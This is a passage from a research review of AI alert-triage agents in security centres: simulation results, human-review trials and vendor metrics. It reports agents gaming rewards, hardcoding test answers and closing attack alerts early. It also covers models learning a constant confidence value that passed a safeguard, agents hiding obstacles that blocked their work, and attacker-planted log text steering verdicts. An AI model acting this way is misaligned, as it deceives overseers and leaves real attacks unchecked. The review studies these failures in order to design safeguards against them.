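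*I2C-GRPO* (2026) trains a Qwen model of the same size on alerts about denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it stops responding. To compute the reward, a program extracts insights from the model's output, matches them against a checklist ranked by importance, and gives more weight to the items at the top.

Canale's reward gives a full point for a correct "benign" verdict, however little thought went into it. A checklist addresses this weakness by also requiring the agent to name the facts that make an alert harmless, which gives it a reason to look for them. But someone must first write a good checklist, and an agent can learn to mention the expected items without investigating. Canale's citation terms show how limited such a reward can be. After training, 99% of the events the model cited on real attacks belonged to the attack, yet it still closed between 16%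 and 27% of the attack alerts.

### How constant confidence disabled a safeguard

Canale used a fixed rule outside the model to guard against overconfident closures. The model could close an alert only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the detection software's risk score was below 0.9. In the first test, this rule kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts that flash-lite had closed (almost half), but recovered only 6 of the 17 lost attacks (about a third). It also added 4.6 false alarms a day.

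The confidence check, which is half of the rule, stopped working with the trained models. Every example in the supervised training data gave the confidence as 0.9, so the models learned to write 0.9 on every answer, which was exactly enough to pass. In one world, the rule overruled 26 of flash-lite's closures and none of the trained models'.

Canale could not test the explanation for the extra closures because the model always wrote 0.9, which didn't show what probability it assigned to an attack. The written summaries repeated a stock sentence from the training data, so they gave an analyst nothing to check either.

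Canale recommends leaving confidence out of the training examples. A program could instead calculate it from the probability that the model assigns to its verdict, then adjust it using alerts that were not in the training data. This method is untested. The general risk is that if a model must state a certain confidence before it may close an alert, training can teach it to state that number.

### Fixed limits on what a model may close

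The remedy that Canale did test limits the model's authority before it sees an alert. The complete system works in three steps:

1. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of the container that isolates it, go straight to analysts.
2. Any other alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more also goes to analysts, without a call to the model.
3. The model sees the remaining alerts and can close one only with a "benign" verdict at a confidence of at least 0.9.

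The detection software was better too. It linked each account to the devices and services that account used, so evidence about one raised the risk score of the others.

Over three worlds, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of those, 102 reached analysts whatever the model answered, and 25 depended on its verdict. Canale tried five models in the final position:

| Model | Worlds | Attacks that depended on it | Lost | False alarms per day |
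|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | first three | | | 17.8 |
| Gemini 4 | first three | 25 | 0 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | first three | 25 | 1 | 11.1 |
| Small model, one supervised epoch | first three | 25 | 15 | 2.2 |
| Small model, one epoch and GRPO | first three | 25 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Small model, two supervised epochs | first three | 25 | 0 | 10.2 |
| Gemini 4 | three fresh | 23 | 4 | 5.8 |

Gemini 4 removed two-thirds of the false alarms and lost no attacks in the first three worlds. That result covers only 25 attacks, so it is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 14%. After settling the design, Canale generated three new worlds, in which Gemini 4 lost 4 of 23 attacks. Two of those four belonged to attack types that Canale had not used when tuning the detection rules.

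The model with the fewest false alarms again missed the most attacks. After one supervised epoch, the small model left analysts 2.2 false alarms a day but missed 15 of the 25 attacks. GRPO then cut the number missed to four, consistent with the run in which reinforcement learning made the model more careful.

Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack events, but it still missed no attacks because each of those attacks had at least one other alert that stayed open. In a centre whose tools raise a single alert per attack, the same verdicts would have left some attacks with no open alert.

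Canale's comparisons of the separate parts suggest that most of the improvement came from the better detection software. In one world, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it ran after the original software and 67% after the improved version, with the same number of false alarms. Across the first three worlds, the limits on confidence and risk kept four more attacks and added 2.5 false alarms a day. Applying the risk limit before the model instead of afterwards changed no decisions but cut model calls by 19%.

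Four attacks out of 127 is a modest gain, but a fixed limit also prevents the model from closing any alert that the rule withholds from it, however a developer trains it. The limit also caps the closure rate, so a manager who wants a higher rate has to change the rule openly. The comparison does not measure these benefits. The protection still depends on the accuracy of the risk score, and a new kind of attack may well get a low score or no alert at all. The system found 88% of attacks of the types its rules were tuned on and 17% of the others.

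Attackers can also write misleading text into the parts of the logs they control, and some of this text led the models to close alerts they would otherwise have left open.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

Canale is the only author, and all of the language-model results come from worlds that one program generated. A model trained and tested on the same program's output may have learned patterns specific to that program, which would make the familiar attacks look easier than they are. The simulated company also records every kind of event and can always match a device to its owner, an advantage few real centres have. Canale has published the simulator, the prompts and the scoring code, so other researchers can repeat the runs.

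The two-day simulated worlds contain about 49 attacks a day in a company of 200 people, and more than half of the training alerts concerned attacks. At the 0.01% base rate cited earlier, hardly any alert would reach a 40% probability of being an attack, so the same reward would favour closing nearly every alert. The effect could therefore be stronger in real deployments than in the simulation, unless developers add attacks to the training data or change the reward.

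The evidence that closures increased is stronger than the evidence for why. Closures increased in all six runs, under three versions of the training. But all six runs started from the same supervised model and used the same 83 test alerts, so there is no good reason to expect the 43–86% range to hold for a larger model or another company's data.

### Reward hacking in coding and research tasks

Researchers have more evidence of metric gaming from software development, where they usually call it "reward hacking". *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that developers train and test coding agents mostly by running automated tests on the agents' code. An agent can earn the reward by solving the problem or by writing code that produces the expected answers only for those tests.

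Measured rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the task. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took one, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so 13.9% of the time. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and classed 57.1% of runs by seven frontier agents as reward hacking.

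Skipping a verification step is the closest of these shortcuts to premature closure. Thaman's comparison of related DeepSeek models also links reinforcement learning with more exploits, the same direction of effect that Canale found. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. A triage agent that investigates properly when the evidence is easy to find may likewise stop early on difficult alerts, where investigation matters most.

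Ambiguity has a similar effect. In *EvilGenie* (2025), three commercial coding agents wrote the expected test answers into their code on at most 2.1% of clear problems, but on 22% to 44% of ambiguous ones. Newer Anthropic reasoning models did this less than older ones, though *EvilGenie* cannot rule out that the behaviour has moved to harder tasks. Many alerts are ambiguous because the same log entries can come from an administrator or an intruder.

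*SpecBench* (2026) uses held-out tests much as Canale uses held-out attack types. Agents build 30 pieces of software, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel, and can see tests of each separate feature. Hidden tests combine the features as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained on the hidden ones and were larger for smaller models. A centre that tests a triage agent only on attack types from its own records is like a developer who runs only the visible tests.

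Telling an agent not to cheat has had limited success. In *BAITBENCH*, a prompt that stressed valid methods lowered the rate of cheating by 6.2 percentage points, and agents often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. Removing the opportunity to cheat worked better. Thaman cut exploits by 87.7% with simple changes to the environment and no loss in completed tasks. This supports setting fixed limits on closing alerts rather than adding another instruction. Cautious instructions may have helped AIDA a good deal on ALERT-BENCH, but those agents had nothing to gain by closing alerts early.

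Premature alert closures are probably harder to catch than coding shortcuts, because they leave no comparable trace and look much like correct closures. An agent that writes test answers into its code leaves them there for a reviewer to find. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants bait in coding tasks so that software can detect cheating automatically.

### Performance targets and unreported obstacles

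*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tests how agents behave when their tasks are tied to a key performance indicator. Each scenario has two versions. One orders the agent to reach a given result, and the other only pressures it to score well, so any rule it breaks is its own choice.

Under pressure to meet a target, agents broke ethical, legal or safety constraints, and some models judged their own actions unethical when later asked to review them. A model may therefore recognise bad conduct and still engage in it. This weakens the case for asking a triage agent to approve its own closures.

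Li's scenarios suggest that a tester could extend the earlier comparison of agents with and without a closure target by adding one that is told only that its team's closure rate is under review. The scenarios do not measure how many alerts an agent would close to meet a quota.

Agents can also hide a shortfall without breaking any rule. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test of this called "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, substantially reduced the omissions.

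Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, is more pessimistic about the unchanged scores. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he interprets equal results as a decline.

OpenAI's tests involved general work tasks and do not establish that training for a score caused the omissions. But missing information is routine in triage. A log may have expired, a search may fail, or the agent may lack permission to read a mailbox. If the agent then closes the alert without reporting the obstacle, the investigation looks finished to the analyst. The software that runs the searches can record each failure, as AIDA's Executor does, and a fixed rule can block closure of any alert with a recorded failure.

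## Trials with analysts who see the agent's verdict

Many centres that use AI still have a person review every verdict before an alert is closed. This review helps only if reviewers notice when the agent is about to close an alert about a real attack. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how often they notice, using an agent that Microsoft sells.

### How the Microsoft trial worked

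The agent triages emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each to label 25 such emails as malicious or not. For every email, the analysts had screenshots, the message text, a list of links and safe copies of any attachments. They could not go back and change an answer.

Bono assigned the analysts to three groups at random:

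- The Control group (52 analysts) received the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- The Aware group (56) received the emails that the agent had judged malicious first, and saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for every email.
- The Blind group (59) received the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but with no verdicts, explanations or mention of AI.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which experts judged malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, which left no mistakes for the analysts to catch, so Bono planted some. To create a wrong "not malicious" verdict, Bono paired a malicious email with an explanation suited to a harmless one. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. The false explanation did not obviously contradict the email.

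Each queue contained 23 emails with correct verdicts, 4 of them malicious and 19 harmless. It also contained one malicious email that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged. The agent therefore appeared to have 80% precision and 80% recall, close to what Microsoft had measured internally on large samples. Bono told the Aware group that about 80% of the "malicious" verdicts and 95% of the "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queue.

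Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email. Bono ranked them on points and on speed, multiplied the two percentiles, and paid between $35 and $85 to everyone who had worked in good faith.

### Where the productivity gain came from

Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts review only the rest. Bono calls this the "resolve-benign" protocol. The Aware group labelled all 25 emails. Bono calculated how the protocol would have performed by combining the group's labels for the emails the agent flagged with the agent's verdicts on the others.

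On that calculation, the Aware group found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the Control group, and F1 rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93. Both figures assume an agent that makes no mistakes. If the agent has 80% precision and recall, the ratio falls to 5.0 and the F1 gain to 48%. Raising the share of malicious emails from 11.8% to 20% as well lowers the ratio to 3.1.

Bono ran the same calculation on the Blind group and estimated that 83% of the 6.5-fold gain came from hiding the emails judged harmless and 17% from the verdicts and explanations. An analyst working by hand reads eight or nine emails for each malicious one, while a perfect agent forwards only the malicious ones. Analysts who see only malicious emails also cannot raise false alarms, which accounts for most of the improvement in F1.

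Bono calculates productivity for the Aware group as:

malicious emails found per minute = πα / T

Here π is the agent's precision, α is the share of correctly flagged emails that the analyst confirms, and T is the average number of minutes spent on a flagged email. The formula omits the agent's recall. If an agent flagged half the malicious emails and closed the other half without an analyst seeing them, its productivity score would stay the same as long as its precision did. Bono reports recall separately, but the "6.5 times" figure, which may be all a buyer remembers, does not account for attacks the agent closed.

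### Wrong verdicts that analysts accepted

The next comparison uses the analysts' answers on all 25 emails. The Control group saw no verdicts, so its column shows how analysts answered unaided.

| Email | Analyst's answer | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent flagged it | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless, agent wrongly flagged it | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
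| Harmless, agent cleared it | Not malicious | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Malicious, agent wrongly cleared it | Not malicious | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time, compared with 17% in the Control group. Each analyst had one such email, so about 26 of 56 people missed it, compared with 9 of 52 in the Control group. In groups of this size, a 95% confidence interval for the increase is roughly 12 to 46 percentage points.

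Bono reports that the analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them, and the first two rows support this. The Aware group also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the Control group did. The extra deference was to "not malicious" verdicts, which close the alert on a real attack when they are wrong.

Those verdicts made analysts less willing to call any email malicious. The Aware group raised false alarms on 14% of the harmless emails that the agent had cleared, compared with 35% in the Control group. An index called d′ measures how well someone can tell two categories apart, with zero meaning pure guessing. Calculated from the published averages, d′ for the emails the agent had cleared is about 1.2 in the Aware group and 1.3 in the Control group. So the Aware group could tell malicious emails from harmless ones nearly as well as the Control group,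 but wanted stronger evidence before contradicting the agent.

Some of that caution was reasonable. Bono had told the Aware group that a cleared email had a 5% chance of being malicious. With four points at stake for a malicious email and one for a harmless one, calling an email malicious raised the expected score only if the chance that it was malicious exceeded 20%. An analyst who accepted all 25 verdicts without reading the emails would have scored 35 points out of 40. The published averages imply about 33 points for the Aware group and 29 for the Control group. Accepting every verdict would also have been very fast, although Bono had safeguards against bad-faith work.

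The 46% therefore includes both automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it enough, and sensible trust in a mostly accurate agent. The pay scheme also rewarded speed, and a centre that gives its reviewers a time target creates a similar incentive.

### Whether people should read what the agent clears

Bono concludes that analysts need not review emails the agent classifies as harmless. Bono argues that reviewing them takes time and adds little protection because "analysts are likely to agree with the agent anyway".

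On the unaltered emails, this is correct, because the agent had missed nothing for a reviewer to find. But catching all 11 malicious emails is compatible with a true recall as low as about 72%, and recall was near 80% in Microsoft's larger internal samples.

The trial's own figures give an idea of what review would add at 80%. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and recall. It clears 882 emails, including about 24 malicious ones:

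| What happens to the 882 cleared emails | Malicious emails recovered | False alarms added | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads them | 0 of 24 | 0 | 0 hours |
| Analysts read them with the verdict (Aware group's rates) | 13 of 24 | 120 | about 26 hours |
| Analysts read them without the verdict (Control group's rates) | 20 of 24 | 300 | about 35 hours |

Even analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict would catch more than half of the malicious emails it missed, which is a substantial benefit. But they would have to read for about two hours to find each one, compared with about four minutes for each malicious email among those the agent flagged. The best argument for closing emails without analyst review is that analysts could use those hours better elsewhere.

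Bono also argues that closing emails unseen does not reduce protection. With the agent at 80% precision and recall, overall recall was 70%, compared with 79% for manual work. After Bono adjusted for the analysts' experience, the gap was four points and not statistically significant (p = 0.497). This is weak evidence of equal protection, because the p-value implies a plausible range from about 15 points worse to 8 points better, much wider than the three-point margin Bono gives as an example in the research question.

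Analysts confirmed 88% of the malicious emails that the agent flagged, so if nobody reads the emails it didn't flag, overall recall is 0.88 times the agent's own recall. The agent would need a recall of about 90% to match the Control group's 79%.

Bono works for Microsoft, which has an interest in the conclusion because its product was already closing these emails without an analyst seeing them at the time of the trial. The headline gains also depend on the most favourable assumption about accuracy. However, Bono randomised the groups, planted mistakes that could have made the product look bad, and published the 46% figure.

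The same figure supports a different conclusion, that reviewers should not see the agent's verdict before they decide. The Control group missed far fewer of the planted emails. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models use security tools, summarises research on people in other fields and reports that they over-rely on an AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation.

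The Control group did not see the verdicts, but it also received the emails in a different order, so comparing it with the Aware group does not isolate the effect of seeing the verdicts. In the Aware group's queue, the wrongly cleared email came after all the flagged emails, among 19 harmless ones, and a long run of harmless emails might make anyone less alert. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group but no verdicts, so its miss rate would separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. Bono publishes the Blind group's contribution to the productivity estimate but not its miss rate.

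A centre could act on both Bono's conclusion and the argument for blind review, because Bono's is about reading every cleared email and not about how to check an agent. It could close most emails the agent judges harmless without anyone reading them, and have analysts read a sample without seeing the verdict. Either kind of review may look better in the trial than it would in practice, because the planted mistakes were emails the agent had recognised as malicious, and the ones it really misses may be harder for people too.

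### From phishing to other alerts

Microsoft expects the practice to cover most of the queue, since more than 90% of reported emails are false positives in most organisations. The company has since replaced the phishing agent with one that, according to its marketplace listing, also classifies and resolves identity and cloud alerts.

Bono's results only partly apply to those alerts. The analysts in the trial had everything they needed in one folder. To check a closed alert about the Singapore login, a reviewer would have to search several systems or rely on whatever evidence the agent had collected, so accepting the verdict would be more tempting.

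Corrections from analysts could improve the agent over time. According to Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent*, the company's agent can currently learn from analysts' feedback only on email and collaboration alerts. If analysts never open the alerts the agent closes, it gets the one-sided feedback described earlier.

### The Dropzone study

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, ran a trial of similar size on more complicated alerts, reported in *Beyond the Hype* (2025). The Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with experience in security operations or incident response to investigate two simulated alerts, either by hand or with an agent from the company Dropzone AI. One alert was about access to a cloud storage bucket, and the other was about failed logins that suggested someone was trying stolen passwords.

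In Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*, analysts took 58 minutes with the agent and 105 without it on the first alert (45% faster), and 30 and 78 minutes on the second (61% faster). Accuracy, defined as correctly deciding whether the case needed further action, was 97% with the agent and 68% without it on the first alert, and 85% and 63% on the second, according to the Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025). The advertised "22–29% more accurate" is therefore a difference in percentage points.

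The size of that gain is uncertain. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports the manual group's accuracy as 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points.

Dropzone describes the study as "commissioned by Dropzone AI". In its press release (2025), the Alliance calls Dropzone a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence on the content of its research.

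Neither organisation's account mentions a wrong AI verdict in either scenario. Both alerts had already been escalated, and the report, as quoted by Virtualization Review, concerns cases "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". If the agent was right, an analyst who copied its verdict would have scored as well as one who checked it. The results support using an agent to help with escalated cases, but they don't show that people catch alerts it wrongly closes.

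Both groups of participants rated their confidence at about 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review infers from this that they did not over-rely on the agent, but people can be just as confident in an answer they copied as in one they worked out.

The Alliance also scored how many of seven expected steps each investigation covered. Completeness fell by 29% between the first and second alerts in the manual group and by 16% in the group with the agent. The Alliance attributes the fall to fatigue, which the agent seems to have reduced. But the two alerts were of different kinds, so the second may have been harder to document fully.

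### What makes people defer

Smaller experiments help explain when people accept a wrong verdict. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people with computing backgrounds, none of them professional analysts, to look for intrusions in network traffic. Their recall rose from 59% when working alone to 75% with GPT-4 as an adviser, although GPT-4 alone reached only 50%. Following its advice, participants changed a wrong answer to a right one in 14 cases and a right answer to a wrong one in five.

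On balance the advice helped, at least among non-experts. But each person judged only four samples, always starting without help, so practice may explain some of the gain. Tariq and colleagues found that the 34 participants in a parallel phishing task were more likely to follow the model's advice when it sounded definite, even when it was wrong.

The style of an explanation also matters. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four styles on 12 analysts and 12 graduate students, who each triaged 16 simulated alerts. Participants took 16.7 seconds per alert and were right 71% of the time with a short written rationale, compared with 19.1 seconds and 82% with a confidence bar and an optional rationale.

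The written rationales were the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. A manager choosing among the four designs by triage time would therefore pick one that encouraged over-reliance. Rajhans, of Palo Alto Networks, cautions that the sample is small, and the accuracy figures do not separate missed attacks from false alarms.

People also check an agent more or less closely depending on its record. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) gave participants a sequence of simulated alerts, some with misleading recommendations. People who first saw several correct recommendations often began to accept them almost automatically, while those who saw an early mistake kept checking long afterwards. The paper doesn't report how many people took part. It also says that everyone saw the same sequence, which makes it hard to interpret a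 comparison between people with different early experiences.

If the pattern is real, it is a serious problem for triage, because attacks are so rare in a real queue that a reviewer would normally see a very long run of correct closures before a wrong one, even from a poor agent. In Bono's trial, one "not malicious" verdict in 20 was wrong, and the analysts knew this.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study suggesting that expertise offers some protection against wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This may matter for alert triage, where reviewers are often junior, but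 reading mammograms is a very different task.

Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts with a fixed rule that escalates an alert only if its confidence score is 70% or more. They report that misleading confidence displays greatly increase missed attacks, but the increase follows from that rule, so it isn't evidence of how real analysts respond. Their trial with real people is still only planned.

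### Reviewers at work

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 people who work in security operations at 17 organisations. As the interviewees delegated more to language models, their main worry shifted from false positives to missing attacks because they relied too much on the models.

In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) observed analysts delegating work to their AI agent for four months at a university's security centre. The agent gathered evidence and drafted a report, and an analyst decided whether to close the ticket. Analysts reused the agent's output in more than 90% of their closing reports, and the heaviest users saved an estimated 30–50% of their time.

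Banstola and colleagues attribute the high reuse to how easily analysts could verify the output. The agent laid out its evidence as an analyst would and added screenshots of the pages it had consulted. This design is sensible because, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is easy compared with working it out. But analysts would reuse the output just as often if they had stopped checking it, so the 90% figure cannot show how many wrong closures they would have caught.

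## What deployed systems and their vendors report

Accuracy figures from live use also don't always show whether analysts still check the agent's work. Elastic is the best case to examine because it runs triage agents in its own SOC and has published how they work, including parts of their instructions.

### Elastic's rise from 60% to 92%

In August 2026, Elastic reported that the accuracy of its triage agents had risen from 60% to 92% without a change of model. It calculates accuracy by comparing the agent's verdict with the closing reason the analyst picks, so the figure measures how often the two agree. Elastic does not say how many cases it counted or how many of them were real attacks.

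The earlier agents saw little beyond the alert itself. They attached long summaries to each case, and analysts found these wrong so often that they stopped reading them. Elastic then rebuilt the process:

1. When a detection rule raises an alert, ordinary software fetches the investigation guide that Elastic's engineers wrote for that rule. It also fetches details about the user, such as whether they joined recently or are about to leave, and the cases that analysts closed on the same rule in the last 30 days.
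2. An agent called the Pattern Finder compares the alert with those cases and works out what percentage were harmless. Its instructions state that the analyst's closing reason "should be seen as the truth".
3. A second agent follows the guide, runs its own searches, and gives a verdict with a confidence level.
4. A third agent writes a summary. Its top lines are for an analyst "who has 5 seconds" and must contain "no hedging".
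5. The analyst sees the summary in the case file and in the team's chat channel, then picks a closing reason. A field for marking the AI as incorrect is optional. A button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct" assigns the case to the analyst, fills in the closure notes and closes it.

The closed case then joins the history that the Pattern Finder reads next time.

Much of this should improve the verdicts. An engineer who designed a rule knows which harmless activity tends to set it off, and a large download looks more suspicious if the employee is leaving next week. Similar background helped a model catch more attacks in Canale's simulation. Elastic's analysts also stay involved, since they must choose a reason for each case they close. Elastic added the one-click button only after the other changes, so the button probably had little to do with the original rise.

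### How agreement can rise without better verdicts

Elastic measured its first figure while analysts were ignoring the summaries and choosing their closing reasons largely without the agent. It measured the second after they had come to trust the agent and were reading its verdict first, as the Aware group did in Bono's phishing trial. Some of the increase may therefore come from analysts shifting their judgments towards the agent's.

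An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Let x be the share of cases the agent gets right, y the share an analyst gets right alone, and f the share in which the analyst adopts the agent's verdict without checking it. If there are only two possible verdicts and the two parties make their mistakes independently, then:

agreement = f + (1 − f)[xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)]

The part in square brackets is how often they agree when working separately, because both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the agent is right 62.5% of the time and the analyst 90%:

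| | No copying (f = 0) | Copying in 80% of cases (f = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's verdicts that are correct | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Analysts' closing reasons that are correct | 90% | 68% |
| Agreement rate | 60% | 92% |

Agreement rises from 60% to 92% although the agent has not improved. The team's records get worse because analysts have copied the agent's mistakes into them.

Elastic's published account contains no evidence that analysts copied the agent's verdicts. Copying in 80% of cases is an extreme assumption, and analysts who had learned to ignore an agent were unlikely to start trusting it unless its verdicts had improved. But an agreement rate cannot distinguish copying from better verdicts.

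Case history alone could also raise an agent's agreement with analysts. Elastic describes a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An agent that used only this history and always answered "false positive" would match the analysts 96% of the time, but it would also close the two alerts that were not false positives. Elastic's agents also run searches, so they won't necessarily do this.

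Because the Pattern Finder treats past closures as truth, it also repeats analysts' errors. If an analyst wrongly attributed the Singapore login to an approved VPN, the Pattern Finder would treat that as fact for the next 30 days. Its instructions describe the closing summary as an analyst's explanation, but software fills in the closure notes when an analyst uses the one-click button. If those notes end up in the same field, the agent could later read its own conclusion as an analyst's.

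The corrections Elastic describes mostly make the agent less suspicious. In its examples, the agent had called harmless activity suspicious and could learn from analysts' notes why that was wrong. Correcting the opposite error requires an analyst to discover that an alert labeled a "false positive" was an attack, which takes much more work than pressing the button.

### Cases that Elastic's agents close alone

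In July 2026, Elastic described a longer pipeline that can close cases without an analyst. Fixed database queries first close alerts that match known harmless patterns. An Initial Triage agent then closes any remaining alerts it confidently judges to be false positives, using about 50,000 tokens for each. Specialised agents investigate the rest, and a Final Review agent either closes the case or leaves it for an analyst. Elastic says the whole process takes under three minutes, compared with 30 minutes or more for an analyst investigating a complex alert by hand.

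Elastic does not let its specialised agents give verdicts, so that one agent's interpretation does not bias the final decision. It also limits how far they can investigate. The agent for Macs has 120 seconds and may trace a suspicious program back through at most two earlier programs. The Final Review agent cannot search for evidence missing from the case. It can decline to close a case with a gap in the evidence, but only if it notices the gap, and AIDA's reviewing agents once missed one.

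Elastic acknowledges that the system can miss edge cases that a human analyst would catch. As a safeguard, an audit trail records a reason code and a note for every automated closure, and analysts can look up any closure. Elastic does not report how often analysts do this or how many attacks they have found this way.

In a later post, Elastic explains how it decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own and reports the agents' accuracy at each confidence level. This is more useful than a single average because only confident verdicts lead to automatic closure. But when an agent closes a case alone, no analyst gives a verdict, so agreement with analysts can no longer serve as a check.

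Elastic's triage product does not close alerts automatically until the customer enables that feature, according to the company's guide, *Journey to AlertZero*. Elastic suggests first comparing the agent's verdicts with analysts' decisions, then enabling automatic closing for one rule at a time. It also tells customers to watch "true-positive escapes", meaning real attacks whose alerts the agent closed, more closely than the size of the alert queue. The guide does not explain how to count these escapes, and the measure of success it names is time saved.

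### What other companies count

Other companies publish much less detail. Torq's *AI SOC Metrics That Actually Matter* gives results from customers of its security automation software, and Dropzone AI reports results from customers of its agents. Binary Defense's *The Metric to Anchor Your Agentic SOC Evaluation On* includes a figure for NightBeacon, the AI system in the company's own SOC. The table also includes Microsoft's internal recall figure for its phishing agent, cited earlier.

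| Company and user | Figure | Measured on | Who set the right answer | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic, own SOC | 92% agreement | Cases that analysts closed | The analyst closing the case | Not given |
| Torq, HWG Sababa | About 55% handled automatically | All alerts in a month | None used | Not given |
| Torq, Carvana | 100% automated | Tier-1 alerts | None used | Not given |
| Dropzone AI, Zapier | 85% less manual investigation | Manual alert investigation | None used | Not given |
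| Dropzone AI, Indiana Farm Bureau | MTTR five times faster | Live alerts | None used | Not given |
| Binary Defense, own SOC | From 20–30 minutes to about 2 | Time per ticket | None used | Not given |
| Microsoft, phishing agent | About 80% recall | Malicious emails in internal samples | Microsoft | About 20% |

"None used" means that the figure would be the same if every verdict were wrong. These figures measure workload and may well be accurate, and several of the customers are large enough for the savings to matter a great deal. But a buyer cannot use them to determine whether the agent closes alerts about real attacks.

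A customer might not notice such misses because they would be rare. ECS, a managed security provider, sends Dropzone AI 30,000 alerts a month. At the 0.01% base rate cited earlier, about three of those would be attacks. An agent that wrongly closed 40% of attacks would miss roughly one a month, among nearly 30,000 correct closures.

Torq warns that an agent with 99% accuracy on easy cases and 60% on hard ones is not 99% accurate. Its definition of the autonomous closure rate includes whether the closures were accurate, but its customer figures leave accuracy out. Torq also expects closure rates to "keep climbing" and advises a customer whose rate has stalled after six months to review the agent's confidence thresholds. Lowering a threshold raises the closure rate even if the agent is no better at recognising attacks.

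Torq recommends starting with a trial period in which the agent's verdicts have no effect and the team compares them with analysts' decisions. This is a good precaution, but Torq then sets a low standard for giving the agent more autonomy, which is that its verdicts match the analysts' in the majority of tier-1 cases. Because nearly all tier-1 alerts are harmless, an agent that closed every one of them would easily meet that standard.

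*6 Agentic AI SOC Metrics* (Lieberman, 2025), written for 7AI, another company that sells triage agents, recommends six measures: the share of alerts that agents handle alone, time to triage, the reduction in false positives, time spent on investigations, the share of alerts escalated, and the improvement in response time. Agent A, the hypothetical agent that closed all 1,000 alerts within seconds, would score very well on all six if the buyer treated fewer escalations as better. Lieberman wants agents to escalate meaningful threats, but none of the six measures would show whether an agent had failed to escalate one.

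### Resolution times in live operations

Torq suggests that if a company's MTTR falls from four hours to 12 minutes, its security chief should tell the board that an attacker's window has shrunk by 95%. But the average can fall this much while a real attacker has as much time as before. If 999 of a centre's 1,000 alerts are harmless and now take 12 minutes each, while the one real attack still takes four hours, the average is 12.2 minutes.

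HWG Sababa's figures are more informative because Torq divides them by priority. Investigation and response times improved by 95% for low- and medium-priority cases and by 85% for high-priority ones, so the gain extended beyond trivial alerts. But a high-priority case can still be a false alarm, and an agent that quickly closed a real attack by mistake would also improve these times.

In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), Bono and other Microsoft researchers found that, across many organisations, adopting Security Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for security staff, was associated with a 30% reduction in mean time to resolution (MTTR). The study is observational. Organisations chose whether to adopt the assistant, and those that did may also have hired staff or improved their detection rules. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out such causes.

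A second Microsoft study, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (2025), comes closer to measuring quality. It found that adoption was also associated with a lower probability that a team would reopen a closed incident. This may mean that teams closed fewer incidents by mistake, but it could also mean that they checked closed incidents less often and so found fewer mistakes. Both studies concern an assistant that helps analysts, and an agent that closes alerts by itself might have different effects.

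### Vendors who want other measures

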